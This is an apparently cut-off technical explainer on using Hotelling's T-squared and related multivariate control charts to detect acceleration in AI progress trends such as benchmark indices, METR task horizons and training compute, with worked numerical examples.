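# Hotelling's T-squared, multivariate CUSUM and multivariate EWMA charts for monitoring several AI trends at once

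## Control charts and the problem of watching several series at once

A multivariate control chart tracks several related measurements together. It turns each new set of measurements into a single number and raises an alarm when that number crosses a preset limit. Engineers developed these charts to catch faults in factory production. The main kinds are Hotelling's T-squared chart, the multivariate cumulative sum chart (MCUSUM) and the multivariate exponentially weighted moving average chart (MEWMA).

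Anyone who follows artificial intelligence has a similar task. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the length of task that AI models can finish on their own, and the computing power behind them all rise over time, more or less together. The observer has to tell whether the whole group has left its old trend or one series has had a noisy quarter. The limit is harder to set than in a factory, because an AI trend may have only a dozen measurements to base it on, while a factory can have thousands.

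### One series and a three-sigma limit

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a modern control chart in a memorandum of May 16, 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. The chart plots one measurement over time, with a centre line at the mean and a control limit above and below it. These are called "three-sigma limits" when they are three standard deviations from the mean, as they usually are. The standard deviation is the typical size of the scatter around the mean. If the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and nothing has changed, a point falls outside the limits with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 observations. The false alarm rate is this probability that a single observation raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

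NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes the customary false-alarm rate of two in a thousand as purely arbitrary and leaves the choice to whoever bears the risk of a pointless search. The three-sigma figure of 0.0027 also assumes that the data are normally distributed. In NIST's example, a count that averages 0.8 exceeds its upper three-sigma limit by chance about nine times in a thousand, compared with roughly one in a thousand under the normal distribution.

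A chart of AI progress has to plot residuals, the differences between observed values and the values the baseline trend predicts for those dates. A raw benchmark score would soon cross any fixed limit even if it rose exactly as expected. The process is in control while the residuals vary only as they did in the baseline. In NIST's usage, "in control" means only that a process is statistically predictable, so a capability that doubles every few months, exactly on trend, is in control even if its level is worrying.

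The baseline, or Phase I, is the m past observations from which the analyst estimates the trend, the mean and the scatter. The monitoring period, or Phase II, is everything after that, which the analyst tests against the baseline. The baseline may contain faults, so the analyst has to check it first. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example with a baseline of 20 small batches. Two batches fall outside the limits and are dropped. A third falls outside the recalculated limits and is dropped too, which leaves 17. The chapter recommends at least 25 batches for charting even one measurement, and more for several. An AI series with a 12-quarter baseline is already well short of that, so it can hardly spare three quarters.

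The other basic quantity is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations until an alarm. It should be long while the process is in control and short after a change. A chart is memoryless if its alarm depends only on the newest observation. For a memoryless chart with independent observations, the in-control ARL is 1/a, where a is the false alarm rate, so three-sigma limits give an in-control ARL of 370.

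Detecting changes quickly conflicts with avoiding false alarms. Suppose a change in trend raises every later residual by two standard deviations. With three-sigma limits, each observation then has a 16% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection takes 6.3 observations on average. Narrowing the limits to 2.6 standard deviations reduces that average to below four, but makes false alarms more than three times as frequent.

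### Several charts side by side

The obvious way to watch p series is to keep p charts. If the series are independent and each chart has false alarm rate a, the chance that at least one chart raises a false alarm in a given period is

$$1-(1-a)^p.$$

With a = 0.0027 and six charts, the combined false-alarm rate is 1.6%, and the ARL of the whole set falls from 370 periods to 62. Widening the limits on every chart to about 3.5 standard deviations would bring the combined rate back to 0.27%. But the formula assumes that the series are independent, which is unlikely for AI series. A new generation of models can raise several benchmark scores and the length of feasible tasks in the same quarter.

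The variance of a series is its average squared distance from its mean, which is the standard deviation squared. The covariance of two series is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if the two tend to be high together and low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 whatever the units. The covariance matrix is the table of all the variances and covariances. It contains six distinct numbers for three series and 21 for six series, and the analyst must estimate them all from the baseline unless they are known from another source.

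For normally distributed series, correlation lowers the chance of a false alarm on at least one chart, because the charts tend to signal together. Six identical series would behave like a single chart, with a combined false-alarm rate of 0.27%. Six correlated charts therefore have a rate between 0.27% and 1.6%, and calculating it requires the covariance matrix. An analyst who widens the limits as if the series were independent overcorrects, and *Multivariate Control Charts* warns that the charts then become even less sensitive to real changes.

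The changes that separate charts miss are a worse problem than their uncertain false alarm rate. For example, two series of residuals might each have a standard deviation of one, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. If one is plotted against the other, two separate three-sigma charts raise an alarm for any point outside a square that extends three units either side of the centre. The points form a tilted oval cloud, stretched along the diagonal on which both residuals have the same sign. An ellipse that leaves out 0.27% of this cloud reaches about 4.4 units from the centre along that diagonal, but only about 2.2 along the other.

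A quarter in which both residuals are +2 and a quarter in which one is +2 and the other −2 both fall well inside the square. When both are +2, their sum is 4, which is unremarkable because such sums have a standard deviation of 1.8 at this correlation. When the signs differ, the difference is 4, but differences have a standard deviation of only 0.9, so the point is more than four standard deviations out and well outside the ellipse. Chance would produce a point this far out, in any direction, about once in 22,000 quarters. For AI trends, this might be a quarter with benchmark scores well above trend and computing power well below it, which a monitor would want to know about.

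The ellipse also contains some points that lie outside the square, such as 3.3 on one series and 2 on the other, because a large residual is less surprising when a correlated series has moved the same way.

The effect also appears in real data. In the 20-batch example, the two measurements have a correlation of 0.92, and the first two batches that the chapter drops look ordinary on each separate chart because only their combination of values is odd.

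The statistician Harold Hotelling founded the multivariate approach with a 1947 paper on wartime tests of bombsights. Each bomb had a range error along the flight path and a deflection error across it, and an ellipse around the target separated normal bombs from defective ones. His first control limits treated the covariance matrix as exactly known. He later reported in *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* that these limits were appreciably wrong, even though the estimate of the matrix had 256 degrees of freedom (roughly, 256 bombs).

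Later writers set out what a multivariate procedure ought to deliver. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, repeat four requirements from the statistician J. E. Jackson:

1. The procedure answers the question "Is the process in control?"
2. It has a specified overall probability of a false alarm.
3. It takes the relationships among the variables into account.
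4. If the process is out of control, it answers the question "What is the problem?"

Separate charts do best on the fourth requirement, since every alarm identifies a series, but they fail the third because they ignore the correlations between series. A single combined statistic uses the correlations but doesn't show which series caused the alarm. In a later overview, *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009) call the fourth requirement the most challenging problem in the field.

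### Average run length or a fixed period

Jackson's second requirement leaves open which probability to specify. Industry usually works from an average run length (ARL), which makes sense in a factory. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a plant that records 30 batches an hour, where an ARL of 370 means about 12 hours of continuous production between false alarms.

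On quarterly data, an in-control ARL of 200 means an average of 50 years before a false alarm. Hardly anyone expects an AI trend estimated from three years of data to hold that long, and no one will be able to check whether the chart achieved that average. People monitoring AI have a shorter horizon, perhaps the next 12 quarters, after which it would be sensible to re-estimate the baseline anyway. The chance of any false alarm within that period is therefore more useful to them than the ARL.

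If a memoryless chart has independent observations and a false-alarm probability of a per quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in n quarters is 1 − (1 − a)^n. This is the multiple-charts formula with quarters in place of charts. To keep this chance at 10% over 12 quarters, a must be 1 − 0.9^(1/12), or about 0.9%.

| False alarm rate per quarter | In-control ARL | Chance of any false alarm in 12 quarters |
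|---|---|---|
| 0.27% (one three-sigma chart) | 370 quarters (93 years) | 3.2% |
| 0.5% | 200 quarters (50 years) | 5.8% |
| 0.87% | 114 quarters (29 years) | 10% |
| 1.6% (six independent three-sigma charts) | 62 quarters (16 years) | 18% |

Medicine has the same problem with horizons, because each patient provides a limited number of measurements. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) converts an ARL of 180 measurements into a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60, a risk that is easy to underestimate from the ARL alone.

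In a memoryless chart, either target determines the other, so the choice between them matters only for charts with memory. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the ARL is a suitable criterion only when run lengths are close to geometrically distributed, as they are in a memoryless chart. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, objects more generally that an ARL constrains only the mean, so false alarms can be concentrated in the early observations while a long tail raises the average. As an artificial example, a rule that raises a false alarm in the first quarter half the time, and otherwise waits until quarter 399, has an ARL of exactly 200.

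A short baseline can make a chart's average run length (ARL) misleading. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, studied a chart for the variance of one measurement, with limits designed for an ARL of 500. With a baseline of only ten samples of five measurements each, the chart had roughly a one-in-ten chance of running past 100,000 observations without a false alarm. These long runs inflate the average, so a designer who adjusts the limits to restore the intended ARL will tighten them and get more false alarms early on. Knoth instead fixes the probability of a false alarm within the planned number of points, and cites a 1985 remark by Yashchin that users typically want a high probability, say 99%, of no false alarm within a set time such as a work shift.

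Quality control also has a precedent. Bersimis and colleagues quote the statistician Woodall, who defines the Phase I false alarm rate as the probability of at least one signal anywhere on the chart. Twelve quarters of AI data look more like Phase I than like an endless production line.

A fixed-period target limits the risk of a false alarm only until the period ends. A monitor who allows a 10% chance of a false alarm in each three-year period has about a 34% chance of raising at least one over 12 years. The choice of 10% is also no less arbitrary than Shewhart's choice of three sigma.

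The limit on the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period holds up better than the ARL guarantee when the quarters are not independent. Nguyen and Wang (2026) show in *Statistical process control via p-values* that if each single test has a false alarm probability of at most a, the chance of any false alarm in m tests is at most m times a, whatever the dependence between them. To guarantee 10% over 12 quarters, the monitor needs a = 0.83% instead of the 0.87% that is enough under independence. The ARL guarantee weakens much more. Without any assumption about dependence, their lower bound on the ARL is about half of 1/a, so a rate chosen to give an ARL of 200 guarantees only about 100.

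## From benchmark scores, task horizons and compute to residuals

A control chart needs one residual per series per quarter, but AI measurements do not come in that form. Companies release models on irregular dates, evaluators revise old scores, and outsiders mostly have to guess how much computing power went into a model. Three series show the range of problems: an index of benchmark scores, the length of task that models can complete, and computing power.

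### A benchmark index

A single benchmark makes a poor long-run series. Weak models all score near zero on it, strong models all score near 100%, and the best models pass through the informative middle quickly. The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining about 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score then follows an S-curve, which in its simplest form is

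$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores of about 200 models. It can compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150.

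In the version of the index table that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI puts the best score at 126.57 at the end of March 2024 and 153.99 at the end of 2025, a rise of nearly four points a quarter. Because Epoch AI estimates the scores jointly, new test results can also change the scores of old models, so anyone monitoring the index should record which version of the table a baseline came from.

### The 50% time horizon

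METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take on tasks that the model would complete in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff run the model six times on each task, fit a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The result describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model itself works.

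Using a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated that the horizon has doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days among models released since 2024. The estimates from the earlier set of 170 tasks were 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. Between the two sets, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. A doubling time of 131 days amounts to 0.7 doublings a quarter, so the revision to GPT-4, at 1.2 doublings, equals nearly two quarters of progress.

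The 228 tasks then became too easy. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on that set, and the uncertainty was already large for shorter horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about five quarters of growth on the 131-day trend.

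METR's further update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated public models on work related to AI research. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Anyone charting "the horizon" therefore has to decide whether it still means coding and similar tasks that computers can check, or something broader. Switching definitions partway through a chart would create a residual even if no model had changed.

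### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies seldom publish it, so most long series consist of outside estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that many used considerably less, and adds that the total includes the later stages of training. The largest models may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but any recent growth rate based on the public estimates is now in doubt.

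The alternative is installed computing capacity, the combined power of the AI chips in service. Analysts can estimate it from chip sales, without knowing anything about a particular model, and it grows fairly smoothly. But it counts chips that answer users' requests as well as chips that train models, so it is less informative about the model released this quarter.

Either version can stay on trend while the other two series depart from theirs. Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability, and Kaplan holds that most recent gains have come from better algorithms. Compute is therefore worth including, because an index above trend would suggest better algorithms if compute were on trend, and more hardware if compute were also above trend.

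Kaplan also published Anthropic's history of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had released its own history the month before. Pretraining loss would make an attractive extra series because the companies measure it directly, but it would miss any acceleration from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards to write code and solve problems.

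### From raw values to standardised residuals

Each series first needs a scale on which steady progress is roughly a straight line. The index already has one, because the S-curve removed the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%. Horizons and compute grow exponentially, so they need a logarithmic scale. Base 2 is convenient because one unit is then one doubling.

The series must then share a quarterly grid. For the index and the horizon, the usual value is the best that any released model had reached by the end of the quarter. For compute, it could be the largest known training run or the installed capacity on that date. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, skips some notable releases and adds others late, so the horizon for a finished quarter can still go up. Anyone monitoring the series must either wait or treat the newest point as provisional.

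Next comes the baseline trend. With the m baseline quarters numbered t = 1 to m, and y<sub>t</sub> the transformed value in quarter t, least squares finds the straight line a + bt with the smallest sum of squared gaps. The residual and the baseline standard deviation are

$$e_t=y_t-(a+bt),\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-2}\sum_{t=1}^{m}e_t^2},$$

and the standardised residual is z<sub>t</sub> = e<sub>t</sub>/s. The divisor is m − 2 because the line already uses up two numbers, its intercept and its slope. In the monitoring period a, b and s keep their baseline values. If the trend predicts a horizon of four hours and the best model reaches eight, the residual is one doubling. With s equal to half a doubling, the standardised residual is 2. Index points, doublings of task length and doublings of compute then all have the same unit, and the monitor can put them in one vector.

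Fitting a straight line assumes steady growth. If growth was already speeding up during the baseline, the line will be too shallow at the end, and later residuals will drift upwards without any new change in the process.

### Which measurement errors reach the residuals

After the logarithm, an error that multiplies every value by the same factor shifts the intercept a but leaves the residuals unchanged. This matters for horizons because METR's human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how that uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, but only the part of that increase that differs between models can affect the residuals, and the gap between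 28% and 47% is just 0.2 doublings. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which would create a bias that grows with task length and could distort the doubling time.

The same reasoning applies to the compute estimates that Kaplan criticised. If they were always twice the true figure, that would not affect the chart. Suppose instead that they were 1.5 times too high at the start of a 12-quarter baseline and three times too high at the end. The fitted trend would then include one doubling of growth that never happened. If the monitor later got correct figures for new models only, compute would appear to drop 1.6 doublings below trend in a single quarter, although no company had cut its spending.

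The remedy is to re-estimate the whole history whenever the measurement changes, where that is possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

Equal steps on a log scale can also represent unequal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked for this in METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30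 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. The flexible curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

If a chart used the corrected horizons, a small gain in ability along the flat stretch would produce a large jump in the horizon, and so a large residual. The affected models date mainly from the time of GPT-4, so many charts would include those residuals in their baseline. This would inflate s and make a real acceleration at longer horizons look smaller in standard deviations than it should.

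METR's published horizons largely avoid this problem, more or less by accident. Because the straight-line method ignores the flat stretch, METR's log horizons are almost a linear function of the ability score that Nguyen and Fithian estimate for each model, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A monitor can therefore chart METR's log horizons unchanged, provided that a residual of one doubling is read as a certain amount of ability above trend, not literally as tasks twice as long. It is unclear whether this will hold for METR's longer tasks, since Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty must stay linear beyond the present range.

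### Nine quarters, three releases

A quarterly grid can contain little information. In Epoch's table, the best index score at the nine quarter-ends from early 2022 to early 2024 takes only three values: 118.62 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 125.80 for its GPT-4 and 126.57 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. A straight line fitted to the nine scores has a slope of 1.25 points a quarter, and s is 1.95 points.

| Quarter-end | Best score | Trend | Residual | Standardised residual |
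|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q1 | 118.62 | 117.70 | +0.92 | +0.47 |
| 2022 Q2 | 118.62 | 118.95 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2022 Q3 | 118.62 | 120.20 | −1.58 | −0.81 |
| 2022 Q4 | 118.62 | 121.45 | −2.83 | −1.45 |
| 2023 Q1 | 125.80 | 122.69 | +3.11 | +1.59 |
| 2023 Q2 | 125.80 | 123.94 | +1.86 | +0.95 |
| 2023 Q3 | 125.80 | 125.19 | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| 2023 Q4 | 125.80 | 126.44 | −0.64 | −0.33 |
| 2024 Q1 | 126.57 | 127.69 | −1.12 | −0.57 |

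The residuals form a sawtooth. Until a better model is released, the score stays the same while the trend keeps rising, so the residual falls by exactly 1.25 points each quarter. The release then pushes it back up. Each residual is therefore largely predictable from the one before, so any chart that assumes independent quarters will not have the false alarm rate it was designed for.

The nine rows come from only three releases, so fitting a line with two coefficients leaves one degree of freedom. The formula for s uses seven because it treats the rows as nine separate measurements. Even the third release adds less information than it seems to, because Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.77 points above GPT-4, while the confidence intervals on the two scores are 13 and 18 points wide.

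The choice of starting date also makes a large difference. At the end of 2021 the best model in the table was Google's GLaM, with 109.02. Adding that quarter to the baseline raises the slope from 1.25 to 1.65 points a quarter and s from 1.95 to 2.80. Suppose a monitor extends each line past the baseline and applies a simple three-sigma limit, ignoring extrapolation error. With the nine-quarter baseline, the best score in 2024 Q3 (136.43, from OpenAI's o1-mini) is 3.2 standard deviations above trend and raises an alarm. With the ten-quarter baseline, the same score is 1.6 standard deviations above trend, and the alarm comes a quarter later.

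The monitor could remove the sawtooth by interpolating, drawing a straight line from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 instead of holding the score at 118.62 for a year. But the interpolated values depend on the next release, so this works for a finished baseline and not for the newest quarter. It also adds no information, because the interpolated rows still come from the same three releases. Longer gaps between observations would reduce the number of repeats but would make the baseline even shorter. Repeats have become less common lately, at least for the index. Only one of the seven quarter-ends from 2024 Q2 to 2025 Q4 has the same value as the one before it.

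### How analysts have tested for acceleration

Analysts have mostly tested whether AI progress has sped up by comparing curves fitted to the whole record. The most thorough example is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examined four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

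To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the early data, measured its prediction error on later data, and repeated this after adding each new observation. This method, expanding-window validation, penalises curves that fit past data closely but predict later data poorly. The main criterion was the prediction error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, including carrying the best value forward and interpolating between releases, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

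Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two separate lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the precise growth rate remained uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes.

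In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for breakpoints, the dates when a straight trend line becomes steeper. It estimated that growth in the index became 90% faster after April 2024 and that growth in METR's horizon became 40% faster after October 2024. The six-month gap between these dates may mean little given the size of the measurement errors.

More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a baseline from 2024 and 2025 describes a slower period than the present.

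All of these analyses are retrospective, whereas a control chart's limit is set before the new data arrive. In its April study, Epoch could divide the models into reasoning and non-reasoning because it already knew that reasoning models had arrived. This is a sensible way to describe what happened, but it gives no false alarm rate. Epoch itself calls its method of ranking the curves approximate and no substitute for a formal test.

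Epoch AI came closer to this in a simulation, where its method reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two or three months, or at most one quarter on the grid. But the simulated data had a single abrupt change, and real accelerations may be gradual.

Epoch's April study also tested its four measures one at a time. Many of the same models appear in all four, so acceleration in three measures is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. How much weaker depends on the covariances between the measures' residuals, which separate curve fits do not use.

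### A three-series example

No one knows the true date or size of a change in the real series, so they make a poor test of whether a chart works. An invented example is easier to check. Suppose a monitor follows a benchmark index, a log horizon and log compute, with a baseline of 12 quarters. In control, every standardised residual has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every pair of series has a correlation of 0.6. Because the standard deviations are all 1, the covariances equal the correlations, and the covariance matrix is

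$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0.6\\0.6&1&0.6\\0.6&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The residuals of quarter t form the vector z<sub>t</sub> = (z<sub>1t</sub>, z<sub>2t</sub>, z<sub>3t</sub>), in the order index, horizon, compute. We assume that they follow a normal distribution and that each quarter brings three new measurements that do not depend on earlier quarters. These assumptions are generous, as the nine quarters of index scores show. The correlation of 0.6 is a moderate value chosen for illustration.

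A monitor who knows neither the trend nor Σ must estimate six trend coefficients and six variances and covariances from 36 baseline numbers. Fitting a line to each series leaves 10 degrees of freedom for estimating Σ, far fewer than the 256 that were too few for Hotelling's first limits.

Suppose the residuals in quarter 13 are either +2 for all three series, or +2 for the index and the horizon and −2 for compute. As with two series, separate three-sigma charts would raise no alarm in either case.

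## Hotelling's T-squared chart

Hotelling's T-squared chart can distinguish the two quarters at the end of the three-series example. It measures how far the whole vector of residuals lies from its expected value, accounting for how the series usually move together.

### From a z-score to T-squared

For one series, the standardised distance from the expected value is the z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the observed value, μ the expected value and σ the standard deviation. Its square is

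$$z^2=\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}=(x-\mu)\,(\sigma^2)^{-1}\,(x-\mu).$$

A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when z² exceeds 9. With p series, x and μ become vectors of p numbers, and the covariance matrix Σ takes the place of the variance:

$$T^2=(x-\mu)'\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu).$$

The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. Σ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of Σ, the matrix counterpart of dividing by the variance. The square root of T² is the statistical distance, or Mahalanobis distance. On a chart of AI trends, μ holds the values the baseline trend predicts, so x − μ is the vector of residuals. Usage varies a little. Fricker (2007), in *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance*, uses the name T-squared when the covariance matrix is estimated and chi-squared when it is known.

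The inverse matrix rescales each series and accounts for the correlations between them. Because of the rescaling, T² is the same whether the analyst starts from raw or standardised residuals. If the series are uncorrelated, T² is the sum of the squared z-scores.

T² also discounts movement that the correlations predict. Suppose the index and the horizon are both two standard deviations above trend. If every correlation is 0.6, the best prediction for the compute residual is +1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.74. A compute residual of +2 is close to that prediction and adds little to T², while a residual of −2 adds much more because it is 4.7 of these smaller standard deviations below the prediction.

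When every pair of series has the same correlation r, the inverse has a simple form, which both Perlman (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's T²-test*, and Bubeliny (2010), in *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data*, write out. For standardised residuals it gives

$$T^2=\frac{1}{1-r}\left[\sum z_i^2-\frac{r}{1+(p-1)r}\Big(\sum z_i\Big)^2\right].$$

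With three series and r = 0.6 this becomes

$$T^2=2.5\,(z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2)-0.682\,(z_1+z_2+z_3)^2.$$

The first term grows with the size of the residuals, whatever their signs. The second term is subtracted, and for residuals of a given overall size it is largest when they all have the same magnitude and sign.

### The chi-squared limit

If the residuals are normally distributed and the process is in control, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of p independent squared z-scores, and it applies even to correlated series because multiplying by Σ<sup>−1</sup> accounts for the correlations. The control limit is the value that T² exceeds at the chosen false alarm rate when the process is in control. At a rate of 0.5% per quarter, the limit is 7.88 for one series, 12.84 for three and 18.55 for six. The chart has no lower limit because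 a small T² only means that the series are close to their trends.

A monitor who prefers a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over 12 quarters needs a false-alarm rate of 0.87% per quarter, which lowers the limit for three series to 11.6. Software may set this rate by default. The program in the textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* uses 1 − (1 − 0.0027)<sup>p</sup>, the combined rate of p independent three-sigma charts. For three series with known Σ, that would give a rate of 0.81% and a limit of 11.8, whereas a rate of 0.27% for the whole chart would require a limit of 14.2.

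All these limits assume that the monitor knows μ and Σ exactly. With estimates from 12 quarters the limit has to be much higher.

### The example, worked through

Take first the quarter in which all three residuals are +2. The sum of squares is 12 and the sum is 6, so

$$T^2=2.5\times12-0.682\times36=5.45.$$

This T² is far below 12.84, so the chart raises no alarm. A T² at least this large would occur by chance in 14% of in-control quarters.

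If the index is at +2, the horizon is at −2 and compute is on trend, the sum of squares is only 8, but the residuals sum to zero, so nothing is deducted. T² is 20.0, well above the limit, and a value this high would occur by chance about once in 5,900 quarters. In the second of the two quarters that separate charts missed, the index and the horizon are at +2 and compute is at −2, which raises T² to 27.3.

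So the chart easily detects when the series diverge, such as when capabilities are ahead of trend and computing power is behind it. The T-squared value barely rises when all three series run ahead of trend together, although that is the pattern most people who monitor AI progress worry about.

### Why a joint acceleration is hard to see

For a common shift, in which every one of the p series moves by d standard deviations, the formula reduces to

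$$T^2=\frac{p\,d^2}{1+(p-1)\,r}.$$

With three series at a pairwise correlation of 0.6, all three would have to be 3.07 standard deviations above trend before T² reached 12.84. By then, ordinary three-sigma charts would already have raised an alarm. If one series rises above trend and another falls below it by the same amount, T² reaches 12.84 when each is 1.60 standard deviations from trend.

Rearranging the example's formula gives T² as the square of the residuals' sum divided by 6.6, plus 2.5 times the sum of their squared distances from their average. The 6.6 is the variance of the sum (three variances of 1 and six covariances of 0.6). As with two series, a large sum is therefore much weaker evidence of a change than a disagreement of the same size.

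The residuals so far were fixed, but a real change in trend shifts their expected values, and each quarter's noise is added to that shift. Bersimis and colleagues note that, when Σ is known, the chart's speed of detection depends on the shift only through its squared statistical distance, which is the T² of the shift itself. If the true shift is +2 in every series, the squared distance is 5.45 and the chance of an alarm in any one quarter is 18%. If the shift is +2 for the index and −2 for the horizon, the chance is 87%. If the shifts persist, the average wait for an alarm is 5.4 quarters in the first case and just over one quarter in the second.

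Bubeliny noticed the same property while studying gene expression, where measurements of related genes are highly correlated. When r is above 0.5, Hotelling's test has more power if one variable shifts than if all of them shift equally. In the three-series example, a shift of 2 in one series has a squared distance of 7.27, while the same shift in all three has 5.45. With many strongly correlated variables, power peaks when about half of them shift. In Bubeliny's two-variable example, with r = 0.9, a shift of one unit in one variable is as easy to detect as a shift of 2.24 units in both, or of 0.51 units in each in opposite directions. Simulations with 10, 15 and 25 variables and estimated covariances gave curves of the same shape.

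Adding more series to a T-squared chart doesn't help it detect a common shift, such as a general acceleration across benchmarks. The squared distance of the shift can never exceed d²/r, while the control limit keeps rising with the number of series, p. For d = 2 and r = 0.6, the maximum squared distance is 6.7, and the chance of detecting the shift in one quarter falls from 21% with one series to 18% with three and 14% with six.

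How far this applies to real AI series depends on the correlation between their residuals, which nobody has measured well. Benchmark scores are highly correlated across models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of benchmark results, and in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in scores. But a strong model tends to beat a weak one on nearly every test, and much of that difference is the trend, which residuals leave out, so the residuals could be much less correlated than the scores. At r = 0.3, the chart would detect the common shift 30% of the time instead of 18%, and if the series were uncorrelated, it would detect the shift 57% of the time.

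One can also argue that the discount is justified. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* treats the 2024 accelerations in its index and in METR's time horizon as consistent with each other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that both may come from a shared measurement artefact, in which case the second series doesn't corroborate the first. If common errors caused the baseline correlation, a new common rise could well be another such error, and T² should give it little weight. But Σ records only how the series moved together in the baseline, not why, so a common rise caused by real progress gets the same discount.

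### A weighted sum aimed at a joint rise

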